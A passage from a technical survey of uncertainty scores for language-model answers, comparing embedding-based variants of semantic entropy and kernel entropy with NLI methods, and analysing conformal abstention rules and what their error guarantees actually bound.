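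Short answers raise a different problem because CSS encodes each answer without the question. The vectors for "yes" and "no" therefore reflect how those words occur in captions, whereas the NLI model in Lin and colleagues' method receives the question along with the answers. Adding the question to each answer before encoding would supply the context, but the repeated words would probably raise the baseline similarity further.

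No independent group appears to have repeated the CSS experiments on these or newer models. The graph scores are still used, generally with NLI weights. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* applies the eigenvalue score to answers from both a question and altered versions of it, and treats a high value as a sign that the question is ambiguous. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) computes all three scores with weights based on entailment, the absence of contradiction, and the share of tokens that two answers have in common, but does not include a version with CLIP.

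## Other scores built on sentence embeddings

CSS is one of several scores that compare answers as vectors. Most of the others replace CLIP with an encoder trained on sentences, and they differ in what they compute from the vectors. These scores are usually compared with semantic entropy, which groups answers with an NLI model. In published tests, the embedding scores roughly match semantic entropy, and the clearest improvement came from retraining the encoder without changing the formulas.

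### Average cosine similarity

The simplest score is semantic embedding uncertainty (SEU), introduced in *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (Grewal, Bonilla and Bui, 2024). SEU encodes each answer with Sentence-BERT and computes the average-disagreement score $U$ from the cosine similarities. It doesn't require grouping the answers or access to token probabilities.

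SEU is meant to fix a problem with semantic entropy, which groups two answers together only if each entails the other. An extra correct detail in one answer can therefore separate them. In one example, the first answer is that mitochondria produce energy for cells, and the second is that they provide energy to cells in the body. The NLI model finds no mutual entailment, so semantic entropy counts two meanings, even though the cosine similarity between the answers' embeddings is 0.974.

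Grewal and colleagues sampled five answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini, on three sets of short factual questions. They report that SEU's AUROC matched or beat that of the other methods in all nine combinations of model and question set, but they show the values only in a chart. For NQ Open, a version of Natural Questions without supporting passages, they also give acceptance rates at the threshold that maximises the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers accepted.

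| Model | SEU: right accepted | SEU: wrong accepted | Semantic entropy: right accepted | Semantic entropy: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.7% | 26.1% | 65.4% | 16.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 75.7% | 22.0% | 66.7% | 17.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 73.5% | 32.9% | 55.7% | 22.6% |

Semantic entropy rejects more of the right answers than SEU does, and Grewal and colleagues conclude from this that it overestimates uncertainty. But it also rejects more of the wrong answers, so the table largely compares a strict threshold with a lenient one. A fairer comparison is the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which is larger for SEU by 2.7, 4.4 and 7.5 percentage points. Ties may explain part of this difference, because semantic entropy is exactly 0 whenever all five answers fall into one group, and no threshold can separate those questions from each other.

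The paper also describes a variant that needs one run instead of five. It fine-tunes the language model to predict the embedding of its own answer, with a spread around that embedding, while writing the answer. This variant did better than an entropy computed from the token probabilities of a single answer, but generally worse than SEU.

### Similarity within and between groups

Semantic entropy has a different problem when answers get longer. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) reports that answers from Llama 3.1 8B averaged 4.1 words on common question sets, against 2.3 for the older Llama 2 7B, and that longer answers split into more groups. If each of ten answers is in its own group, discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 whether the answers are close paraphrases or have nothing in common.

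Their score, semantic nearest neighbor entropy (SNNE), drops the groups and uses all the pairwise similarities:

$$\mathrm{SNNE} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp\!\left(\frac{a(r_i,r_j)}{\tau}\right).$$

An answer with close neighbours has a large inner sum and lowers the score. Answers that semantic entropy would put in other groups also contribute to the sum, in proportion to the exponential of their similarity. A smaller $\tau$ gives the closest neighbours more weight. Discrete semantic entropy is the special case where $\exp(a/\tau)$ equals $1/M$ for two answers in the same group and 0 otherwise, which makes the inner sum the group's share of the answers.

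With ten answers per question, SNNE had a higher average AUROC than semantic entropy on all six models that Nguyen and colleagues tested. The averages cover five question sets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD (reading comprehension, asked here without the passage), SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) and BioASQ (biomedicine). SNNE led by 0.83 to 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 to 0.80 on Phi-3-mini, but only 0.80 to 0.79 on Llama 2 7B, which fits the explanation about length.

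These results used word overlap (ROUGE-L) to measure similarity, however, not embeddings. Nguyen and colleagues tried embeddings only on translation and summarisation, with Phi-3-mini and an encoder that ranked first at the time on MTEB, a leaderboard for embedding models. They graded the outputs once with ROUGE-L and once with BERTScore, which compares token vectors. The next table gives the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

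| Similarity in SNNE | Translation, ROUGE-L | Translation, BERTScore | Summarisation, ROUGE-L | Summarisation, BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| NLI entailment | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.57 |

Embeddings are slightly better than NLI on translation and level with it on summarisation. Neither beats counting shared words.

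The formula also seems unlikely to be responsible for the gains in question answering. At $\tau = 100$ the exponentials are almost straight lines, so SNNE gives close neighbours almost no extra weight and should rank questions almost exactly as the plain average overlap does. That average is one of the paper's own baselines, with an AUROC of 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.75 on Phi-3-mini. Yet SNNE at $\tau = 100$ has 0.830 and 0.834, about the same as at any other $\tau$ in the paper, so the extra weight on close neighbours cannot explain the gain. Perhaps the baseline measured overlap differently.

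### The entropy of a similarity matrix

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, generalise semantic entropy in another way. They build a kernel $K$, a symmetric matrix of similarities with no negative eigenvalues, and scale it so that its diagonal sums to 1. The eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ then also sum to 1, and one can take their entropy as if they were probabilities. This is the von Neumann entropy, which comes from quantum physics:

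$$\mathrm{VNE}(K) = -\mathrm{Tr}[K\log K] = -\sum_{k}\lambda_k\log\lambda_k.$$

For two answers with similarity $c$, the kernel and its eigenvalues are

$$K = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & c\\ c & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda_1 = \frac{1+c}{2},\quad \lambda_2 = \frac{1-c}{2}.$$

| Similarity $c$ | Eigenvalues | Von Neumann entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.562 |
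| 0.8 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |

Discrete semantic entropy can return only the first or last of these values, because it treats the two answers as either the same in meaning or different. The kernel version can also return values in between. With more answers, a kernel made of perfect blocks, one for each group, has one non-zero eigenvalue per group, equal to the group's probability, so the kernel version again equals semantic entropy.

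Kernel Language Entropy (KLE) does not use embeddings. An NLI model compares each pair in both directions, and each direction adds 1 to the weight of the link for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. From the weight matrix $W$ and the degree matrix $D$, KLE computes the heat kernel

$$K_t = e^{-t(D-W)},$$

which describes how heat would spread along the links in time $t$. Two answers can thus become similar through a third that resembles both. KLE then rescales the kernel so that every diagonal entry is $1/M$, and takes the entropy.

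Nikitin and colleagues tested 12 models on five datasets. On Llama 2 70B Chat, the heat-kernel version raised the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and from 0.62 to 0.76 on SVAMP. On Falcon 40B Instruct the gains were mostly smaller, and on Natural Questions the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.76. In later tests, Nguyen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.78 for this version on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.77 on Phi-3-mini, both below semantic entropy.

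Whether partial similarity between answers should lower the uncertainty score also depends on the question. Nikitin and colleagues argue that a model that alternates between names such as "Kolmogorov" and "Laplace" should count as less uncertain than one whose answers are unrelated. That is reasonable if both names are acceptable answers, but if only one person fits, at least one answer is wrong, however much the two mathematicians have in common.

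They name kernels on embeddings as future work, and Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, carried out that idea:

1. Sample ten answers, convert them to lower case, remove punctuation and put the question in front of each.
2. Encode them with BGE, a general-purpose embedding model trained by contrast, to get vectors $e_1,\dots,e_{10}$.
3. Give each pair the weight $w_{ij} = \exp\big(-\|e_i-e_j\|^2/(2\sigma^2)\big)$, where the bandwidth $\sigma$ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance.
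4. Compute the heat kernel with $t = 0.3$, rescale it and take the von Neumann entropy.

The tests covered six models from the 2023 Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral families, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 400 questions from each of the same five datasets. The mean AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset was 0.793 for EGKE, 0.792 for semantic entropy and 0.766 for the NLI version of KLE. EGKE clearly improved on KLE but only tied with semantic entropy, the older method. These two also tied on mean AUARC, at 0.553 and 0.552.

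The results by dataset are more informative than the average.

| Dataset | Mean AUROC, EGKE minus semantic entropy | Models on which EGKE was ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | +0.014 | 5 of 6 |
| SQuAD | +0.011 | 5 of 6 |
| TriviaQA | +0.008 | 4 of 6 |
| BioASQ | −0.001 | 1 of 6 |
| SVAMP | −0.025 | 0 of 6 |

Each AUROC has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.04, but a loss on all six models is unlikely to be chance. SVAMP answers are numbers, and a general-purpose encoder may well place "12" and "13" close together when the rest of the text is identical, even though they are different answers to an arithmetic problem.

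Even the tie depends on the bandwidth. Sankalpana and colleagues tried seven values on the same models and datasets they report results for, and kept the best, $\sigma = 0.1$. At $\sigma = 0.2$ the mean AUROC drops to 0.769, about the level of KLE. The best value was also the smallest they tried, so a smaller one might do better.

For vectors of length 1, the weight equals $\exp(-(1-\cos)/\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a cosine of 0.99 gives a weight of 0.37, and a cosine of 0.95 gives 0.007. The method works best when it treats all but the closest pairs as unrelated, which discards most of the differences in similarity that embeddings were supposed to capture. This is probably necessary because the same question precedes every answer, which raises all the cosines.

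### Grouping the vectors

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) keeps semantic entropy and changes only how the answers are grouped. It encodes each answer together with its question using supervised SimCSE, an encoder trained contrastively on ordinary sentences, and groups the vectors by K-medoids. This algorithm searches for $K$ answers, called medoids, that keep the distances from all answers to their nearest medoid small, and groups each answer with its nearest medoid. A user can read the medoids to see which meanings the method has found, which the entropy of a kernel does not show.

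The number of groups, $K$, is difficult to choose. The method tries values from 2 to 10 and rejects any grouping where some group's average distance to its medoid is too large. It rates the remaining groupings by the Davies–Bouldin index, which is low when groups are tight and far apart, and stops adding groups once the improvement levels off. It then sums the token-based probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy over the groups. Because it needs token probabilities, it does not work with models that return only text.

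The search starts at two groups, and the method uses a single group only if all the vectors are identical to within a distance of $10^{-8}$. Ten correct paraphrases of "Canberra" would therefore normally fall into at least two groups and get a positive entropy. Lower-casing and removing articles make this rarer for one-word answers but cannot prevent it for sentences.

Raveendran and colleagues tested four models on the same five datasets. Their embedding version had a mean AUROC of 0.791, against 0.786 for semantic entropy, and a mean AUARC of 0.545, against 0.541. It had the higher AUROC in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. SVAMP was again the weakest dataset, with losses on three of the four models. They chose the method's two adjustable limits from 450 combinations of values, separately for each model and dataset, by cross-validated AUROC. Semantic entropy received no comparable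 tuning, and this difference alone could explain the 0.005 advantage in AUROC. The paper also shares three authors and many baseline figures with the EGKE paper, so the two are not independent confirmations.

### NLI against embeddings

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* describes NLI output as graded and directional, and embedding similarity as continuous and symmetric. Cosine similarity therefore cannot show which of two answers is more specific, or whether two answers with low similarity conflict or just discuss different things. Yet most NLI-based scores use little of this extra information, because they average the two directions or require entailment in both.

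Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured how a general sentence encoder and an NLI model fail, using 1,000 pairs of answers per test. When they changed only the key fact in a correct answer, the encoder still gave the two versions an average cosine similarity of 0.91. When they paired correct answers of very different lengths, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence about the capital of France, the NLI model gave an average similarity of only 0.29.

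The encoder's failure to separate contradictory answers undermines the argument for SEU. Grewal and colleagues present a cosine of 0.893 between two accurate descriptions of heating ice as evidence that embeddings capture shared meaning, but contradictory answers in the tests by Hoche and colleagues had a higher average cosine. Even if the two groups used different encoders, a high cosine does not establish that two answers agree.

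Vectors from inside the answering model are no better than sentence embeddings. Hoche and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.87 for pairs that name different capitals but end with the same words. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in LVLMs with Semantic Gaussian Processes* (2025) compares both kinds of vector for models that answer questions about images. With perfect similarities, the largest eigenvalues of the similarity matrix would equal the group sizes, and the two largest would have averaged 10.0 and 5.0. They averaged 8.4 and 4.0 with an external sentence encoder and 11.7 and 1.9 with internal vectors, which suggests that internal vectors don't fully separate the smaller group from the larger.

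Hoche and colleagues then trained an encoder for this specific job. They sampled several answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each question in NQ Open, and a second language model marked them right or wrong. Each training example has two right answers, $a$ and $p$, and one wrong answer $n$ to the same question. With $s$ for the cosine similarity, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; s(a,n) - s(a,p) + 0.2\big).$$

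The training loss falls to zero once the right answers are closer to each other than to the wrong one by at least 0.2. The wrong answer shares their topic and often their phrasing, so the encoder has to rely on the fact at issue to tell them apart. The encoder also takes the question as input along with each answer.

The trained encoder replaced the NLI models and general-purpose vectors in four existing kinds of score, including semantic entropy and KLE. It improved the scores in 120 of 126 comparisons over 18 combinations of models and datasets, some with images. The best version had a mean AUROC of 0.76, against 0.68 for the strongest existing method. EGKE, Embedding Semantic Entropy and SNNE gained at most 0.025 on average over semantic entropy in their own tests. KLE gained about 0.09 on Llama 2 70B Chat, but in the later tests on smaller models it fell slightly behind semantic entropy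 on average. BGE and SimCSE are contrastive encoders too, so what an encoder learned to separate seems to matter more than contrastive training itself. Two wrong answers that agree never appear as a matching pair in training, so the encoder could in principle learn which answers look right. Hoche and colleagues maintain that it groups agreeing answers whether or not they are true.

The other argument for embeddings is that they require less computation. The table shows how many model runs are needed to compare ten answers after the language model has generated them. For semantic entropy, the lower number applies when all answers agree, assuming the program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group.

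| Score | Runs to compare ten answers | Mean AUROC | Semantic entropy in the same tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 18 to 90 (NLI) | | |
| KLE, heat kernel | 90 (NLI) | 0.766 | 0.792 |
| EGKE | 10 (encoder) | 0.793 | 0.792 |
| Embedding Semantic Entropy | 10 (encoder) | 0.791 | 0.786 |
| SNNE with word overlap | none | 0.820 | 0.795 |

SEU also needs ten runs of an encoder, but fewer runs do not always mean less computation. The encoder that Nguyen and colleagues tried has 7 billion parameters, while the usual NLI model has about 0.4 billion, so ten runs of the encoder can take as much computation as ninety runs of the NLI model.

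*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* compares 24 methods across four models and four dataset settings and finds that none is consistently best. Methods that combine several signals, such as agreement between samples and the model's stated confidence, did well in most conditions. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) presents another benchmark. According to Nguyen and colleagues, SAR, which weights token probabilities by semantic similarity, previously led this benchmark but becomes less effective as outputs get longer. Unlike SEU and EGKE, SAR needs access to token probabilities.

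For short factual answers, an off-the-shelf encoder is a reasonable substitute for NLI when speed matters, but the evidence favours NLI for numerical answers. Both recommendations are based on tests of small open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, even in the papers published in 2026.

### No threshold with a known error rate

All of these scores use arbitrary scales. An SEU of 0.2 cannot be compared with a semantic entropy of 0.2, and zero does not always mean full agreement. With the settings used for EGKE, ten identical answers get an entropy of 1.30, and ten unrelated ones get 2.30. The choice of scale does not affect AUROC, but anyone who wants to reject doubtful answers has to pick a cut-off.

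Grewal and colleagues chose a cut-off using questions whose answers they already knew. On Llama 3.1 8B, it accepted 77.7% of the right answers and 26.1% of the wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 25% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it is right a fifth of the time and the acceptance rates stay the same, 57% are wrong. A user can't determine from the score or its AUROC which cut-off would keep that share below, say, 10% on new questions.

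## Deciding whether to answer or abstain

A question-level score becomes an abstention rule once someone fixes a cutoff. The system answers if the uncertainty score is at or below the cutoff and otherwise replies "I don't know". Conformal methods choose the cutoff from calibration questions, but they differ in what they guarantee. Suppose a system handles 1,000 questions with these results:

| | Model's answer is right | Model's answer is wrong | Total |
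|---|---|---|---|
| System answers | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| System abstains | 260 | 540 | 800 |

The joint error rate is the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, here 60 of 1,000, or 6%. The conditional error rate is the share of its answers that are wrong, here 60 of 200, or 30%. Someone deciding whether to rely on an answer needs the conditional rate. The table also shows the share of right answers that the system lets through, 140 of 400, or 35%.

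### How ACSE scores a question

*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) presents ACSE, a method that combines sentence embeddings, a variant of semantic entropy and a conformal cutoff. ACSE computes a base score as follows.

1. Sample ten answers at temperature 0.3, a setting that favours the likelier tokens.
2. Encode each answer with MiniLM, a small sentence encoder.
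3. Group the answers by hierarchical clustering. Each answer starts as its own group, and the algorithm keeps merging the two groups with the smallest average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) until that distance exceeds 0.35.
4. Assign every answer partly to every group. For answer $i$ with vector $v_i$ and group $k$ with centre $c_k$, the assignment is

$$s_{ik} = \frac{a_{ik}}{\sum_{l} a_{il}}, \qquad a_{ik} = \frac{1+\cos(v_i,c_k)}{2}.$$

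5. Average the assignments over the ten answers to get a weight $P_k$ for each of the $K$ groups, and compute

$$u = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_k \log P_k.$$

Dividing by $\log K$, the largest possible entropy for $K$ groups, keeps $u$ between 0 and 1. If there is only one group, $u$ is 0.

ACSE then raises the score when the groups look unreliable. It computes five features, each between 0 and 1:

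- the base score $u$;
- half the cosine distance between the answer that the system would return and the centre of the dominant group, which is the group with the largest weight;
- the average of that half-distance over all answers in the dominant group;
- $\kappa$ divided by the number of answers in the dominant group, capped at 1, where $\kappa$ is the median size of the largest group across the calibration questions;
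- the margin $\max(0,\, 1-u/\tau_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\tau_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the 75th percentile of $u$ on the calibration questions.

The experiments give the features equal weight, so their average $B$ determines the inflation factor $\lambda$ and the final score $\hat u$:

$$\lambda = \frac{2}{2-B}, \qquad \hat u = \frac{\lambda u}{1+(\lambda-1)u}.$$

This multiplies the odds $u/(1-u)$ by $\lambda$, which lies between 1 and 2, so it raises a score by at most 0.17 and leaves a score of 0 unchanged. The margin feature, which is meant to penalise overconfidence, is largest when $u$ is 0, where it has no effect. The group-size feature also becomes useless if the median $\kappa$ is 10, because it then equals 1 for every question. This is likely when the model's answers to the same question usually agree.

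### The Sydney example

Karimi and colleagues illustrate ACSE with a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia in nine of ten samples and Canberra in one. They give weights of 0.87 and 0.13 and a base score of 0.55 (the formula gives 0.56). The cutoff is 0.58, so the system would give the wrong answer if it used the base score alone. Inflation raises the score to 0.62, and the system abstains.

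The weights depend on the cosine $c$ between the two groups. If the answers within each group have identical vectors, an answer has similarity 1 to its own centre and $b = (1+c)/2$ to the other. The weight of the Sydney group is then

$$P_{\text{Sydney}} = \frac{0.9 + 0.1\,b}{1+b}.$$

A weight of 0.87 requires $b = 0.04$, which means a cosine of about −0.92. The vectors for the Sydney and Canberra sentences would have to point in almost opposite directions, although the sentences answer the same question and share most of their words. The next table shows more plausible cosines.

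| Cosine between the groups | Groups after clustering | Weights | Base score $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.92 | 2 | 0.87 and 0.13 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.63 and 0.37 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.54 and 0.46 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At a cosine of 0.7, the clustering step merges the two groups, because their average cosine is above the 0.65 threshold. That leaves a single group, so ACSE gives the question the lowest possible score and would return Sydney whatever the five features were. Without the merge, the soft assignment would give weights of 0.53 and 0.47 and a score close to 1.

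Soft assignment thus makes the base score nearly binary. For two tight groups with a non-negative cosine, a nine-to-one split scores at least 0.95, while an even split scores 1. Without soft assignment, the nine-to-one split would score 0.47. A small change in cosine around 0.65 also moves the score from nearly 1 to 0, although the method was meant to avoid the instability of hard grouping. Making the assignments proportional to $\exp(\cos/T)$, where $T$ is a temperature, would separate the uneven split from the even one again. With $T = 0.1$ and a cosine of 0.6, the nine-to-one split would score 0.51. Karimi and colleagues chose their formula partly because it needs no temperature.

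The inflated score in the example is also slightly too high. Raising 0.55 to 0.62 requires $B = 0.50$. With equal weights and identical Sydney answers, the two distance features are 0, the group-size feature is at most 1, and $u$ and the margin add up to at most 1. That limits $B$ to 0.40 and the final score to 0.60, which would still make the system abstain.

### The ACSE guarantee

To set the cutoff, ACSE takes the calibration questions whose returned answer is right and finds the $1-\alpha$ quantile of their scores. A new question with a right answer is exchangeable with these, so the standard conformal argument gives

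$$\mathbb{P}\big(\hat u(X) \le \hat\tau \mid \text{the returned answer is right}\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $\hat\tau$ is the cutoff. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the system lets through at least 90% of the right answers on average.

According to the abstract, the error rate among accepted answers stays below a level the user chooses, but the theorem does not imply this. A system that answers every question accepts all the right answers, so it satisfies the theorem however many of its answers are wrong.

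The paper's results show how far apart the two rates can be. With Mistral 7B on TriviaQA, a cutoff that accepts 95% of the right answers also accepts 31% of the wrong ones. As with the SEU cutoff in the previous section, the conditional error depends on the model's accuracy. At these acceptance rates, it is about 10% if the model is right on 75% of questions and more than 50% if the model is right on only 20%, although the guarantee holds in both cases.

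ACSE computes the constants $\kappa$ and $\tau_{\mathrm{ref}}$ from the calibration questions and then uses the same questions to set the cutoff, which could disturb exchangeability. Karimi and colleagues argue that this is harmless because the constants use no labels, but avoiding labels is not sufficient in general. For example, a score equal to the distance from a question to the nearest calibration question would use no labels, yet it would be 0 for every calibration question and positive for any new one. The cutoff would be 0, and the system would reject every new question.

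*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that exchangeable variables remain exchangeable after a transformation if reordering its outputs always corresponds to reordering its inputs. ACSE's constants depend on the calibration questions but not on the new one. Swapping the new question with an old one can therefore change the constants, which strictly speaking leaves a gap in the proof.

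In practice the effect should be tiny. The experiments use 1,200 calibration questions per dataset, so one more would barely move a median or a 75th percentile. Group sizes are whole numbers, so $\kappa$ would usually not change. An exact guarantee is easy to restore by computing the constants from separate unlabelled questions, or by including each new question when computing the constants and then recomputing the calibration scores.

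### ACSE's reported results

ACSE's headline result is an AUROC of 0.88 on TriviaQA with Mistral 7B. Token entropy, a weak baseline that uses only the probabilities of individual tokens, scored 0.65, semantic entropy scored 0.73, and CAP, an earlier conformal abstention method, scored 0.80. ACSE also led on CoQA, Natural Questions, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and part of MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), with AUROCs from 0.80 to 0.87. On TriviaQA with the newer Llama 3 8B, it led Kernel Language Entropy by only 0.02 (0.872 to 0.851).

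Karimi and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to inflation, which raised the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.88 on TriviaQA. This is a surprisingly large effect for an adjustment that can at most double the odds and doesn't change questions with a single group. The AUROC also depended heavily on the clustering distance. It was 0.83 at the chosen distance of 0.35, but 0.78 at 0.20 and 0.75 at 0.50. The paper describes a calibration set and a test set but no separate data for choosing this distance, so the method's lead may partly reflect tuning. Replacing MiniLM with any of three other encoders changed the AUROC by at most 0.003.

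The abstention results are harder to interpret. The last column below is calculated from the others. For example, at $\alpha = 0.05$, the accepted right answers make up $0.554 \times 0.956 = 53.0\%$ of all questions. If these are 97.1% of the model's right answers, its accuracy must be 54.5%.

| $\alpha$ | Right answers accepted | Questions answered | Wrong among answered | Implied accuracy of the model |
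|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97.1% | 55.4% | 4.4% | 54.5% |
| 0.10 | 92.3% | 75.8% | 8.8% | 74.9% |
| 0.20 | 83.5% | 89.4% | 17.8% | 88.0% |

The model's accuracy cannot depend on the cutoff, so these rows cannot describe the same answers. In the row for 0.20, the system accepts wrong answers on 15.9% of questions, although the model is wrong on only 12.0%. Under the published rule, a larger $\alpha$ also means a lower cutoff, which should reduce the number of questions answered, but the number rises. Perhaps the last two measured columns come from a different cutoff, chosen to keep the conditional error below $\alpha$. Until someone resolves this, the table is not good evidence that ACSE controls either error rate.

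Karimi and colleagues also report expected calibration errors of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03 at the three levels of $\alpha$, and Brier scores of 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is unclear why these figures vary with $\alpha$, since the uncertainty score does not depend on it, but they may cover only accepted answers.

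All this requires ten samples per question. On Llama 3 8B, ACSE took 5.5 seconds per question, including 4.2 seconds for sampling, compared with 0.9 seconds for a single answer.

### Limiting wrong answers among all questions

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from missed answers to other kinds of loss. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies it to abstention. The loss on a question is 1 if the system answers incorrectly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains, so the expected loss is the joint error rate.

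Here the score is a confidence, so the system answers when the score is at or above a cutoff $t$. Let $W(t)$ be the number of the $n$ calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly at cutoff $t$. The method picks the lowest cutoff that satisfies

$$\frac{W(t)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

With 800 calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, it allows up to 79 wrong answers.

The added 1 allows for the new question, which might also get a wrong answer. If we knew the new question's score and whether its answer was wrong, we could choose the lowest cutoff at which the system wrongly answers at most a share $\alpha$ of all $n+1$ questions. By exchangeability, the new question is equally likely to be any of them, so the probability of answering it wrongly would be at most $\alpha$. The actual cutoff is at least as high, because the rule counts the new question as answered wrongly. Raising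 a cutoff can turn wrong answers into abstentions but cannot create wrong answers, so the bound still holds.

The proof relies on the loss never increasing as the cutoff rises. Like marginal coverage, the guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. A small calibration set can force the system to abstain on every question. With 15 calibration questions, the left side is at least 1/16, or 0.0625, so no cutoff meets a target of 0.05. At that target, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues report 100% abstention with 10 and 15 calibration questions, and some answers with 20 or more.

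The experiments tested Gemini Pro, a Google model from 2023, on TriviaQA and on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. The system generates one answer without randomness and samples ten more at random. Its confidence is the number of samples that Gemini itself judges to match the first answer. A finer version uses Gemini's token probabilities to calculate an expected number of matches. The baseline measures confidence by the answer's log-probability, which needs no samples. The table shows results for the largest calibration sets, 3,200 and 800 questions. The last column is the joint error divided by the share of questions answered.

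| Questions and target | Confidence score | Joint error | Abstention | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Matches | 1.5% | 40.5% | 2.5% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Expected matches | 3.5% | 33.1% | 5.2% |
| Temporal Sequences, 5% | Log-probability | 3.8% | 61.4% | 9.8% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Matches | 0% | 100% | n/a |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected matches | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20% |
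| TriviaQA, 10% | Log-probability | 6.2% | 54.4% | 14% |

The joint error is below its target in every row. But on TriviaQA, with the expected number of matches, the system answers only about a third of the questions and gets a fifth of those wrong. A joint bound of $\alpha$ limits the conditional error to $\alpha$ divided by the share of questions answered, so the limit loosens as the system abstains more. When a system answers 35% of questions, a 10% joint bound allows up to 29% of its answers to be wrong.

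On TriviaQA, the log-probability also gave fewer abstentions and a lower error rate than the expected number of matches, even though it needs no sampling. The sampled scores did better on Temporal Sequences, where answers are often longer. The plain match count failed on TriviaQA because too many answers were wrong to meet the 10% target, even when all the samples agreed.

These figures depend on automatic grading. For Temporal Sequences, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues estimate that the true error rate could be up to five percentage points higher than the measured rate, a gap as large as the 5% target.

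The paper also tests cutoffs whose error limit is meant to hold with 95% probability over calibration sets, instead of on average. Some of these results cannot follow from the printed formulas. With ten calibration questions and no errors, the relative-entropy formula gives an upper bound of 34% on the joint error, so the system should abstain on every question at a 10% target. But the paper reports only 0.4% abstention on Temporal Sequences.

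### Limiting wrong answers among those given

Conformal risk control requires an error measure that never rises as the cutoff for answering gets stricter, but the conditional error rate, the share of given answers that are wrong, can rise. If a system gives ten answers and one is wrong, the rate is 10%. If a stricter cutoff then removes five of the right answers, the rate rises to 20%.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, rewrite the condition to avoid the changing denominator. Let $S$ be 1 if the system answers and 0 otherwise, and let $E$ be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. If the system answers at least some questions, the conditional error is at most $\alpha$ exactly when

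$$\mathbb{E}[S(E-\alpha)] \le 0.$$

At $\alpha = 0.15$, each wrong answer adds 0.85 to the total and each right answer subtracts 0.15. Raising the cutoff can increase or decrease the total, so Lin and Dong require the condition to hold on the calibration set, with a small margin, at the chosen cutoff and at every stricter one. Their guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds in the limit as the calibration set grows. With two small open models and a target of 15%, the average conditional error was 14.3% on CoQA and 13.8% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The system answered 46.2% of the questions on CoQA and 58.7% on MedMCQA.

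A guarantee for a finite calibration set is possible with a standard binomial test. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) fixes a list of possible cutoffs in advance and counts, for each one, the calibration questions answered ($N$) and the wrong answers among them ($W$). If the true conditional error were $\alpha$, the probability of seeing so few wrong answers would be

$$p = \mathbb{P}\big(\mathrm{Bin}(N,\alpha) \le W\big).$$

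A very small $p$ is strong evidence that the true rate is lower than $\alpha$. To be 90% sure that no cutoff passes by luck, we can divide the 10% failure probability equally among the cutoffs. With ten cutoffs, each passes only if its $p$ is at most 0.01. If no answer is wrong, this takes at least 44 answered calibration questions for an $\alpha$ of 10%, 29 for 15%, 21 for 20% and 13 for 30%. With one wrong answer, the minimum for 10% rises to 64. The test assumes independent questions from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

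If the rates in the TriviaQA result with expected matches held on 800 calibration questions, the system would answer about 278 of them and get 57 wrong. Those counts would be enough for the test to certify a conditional error of at most 30%, but not 25%, even though the observed rate is about 20%.

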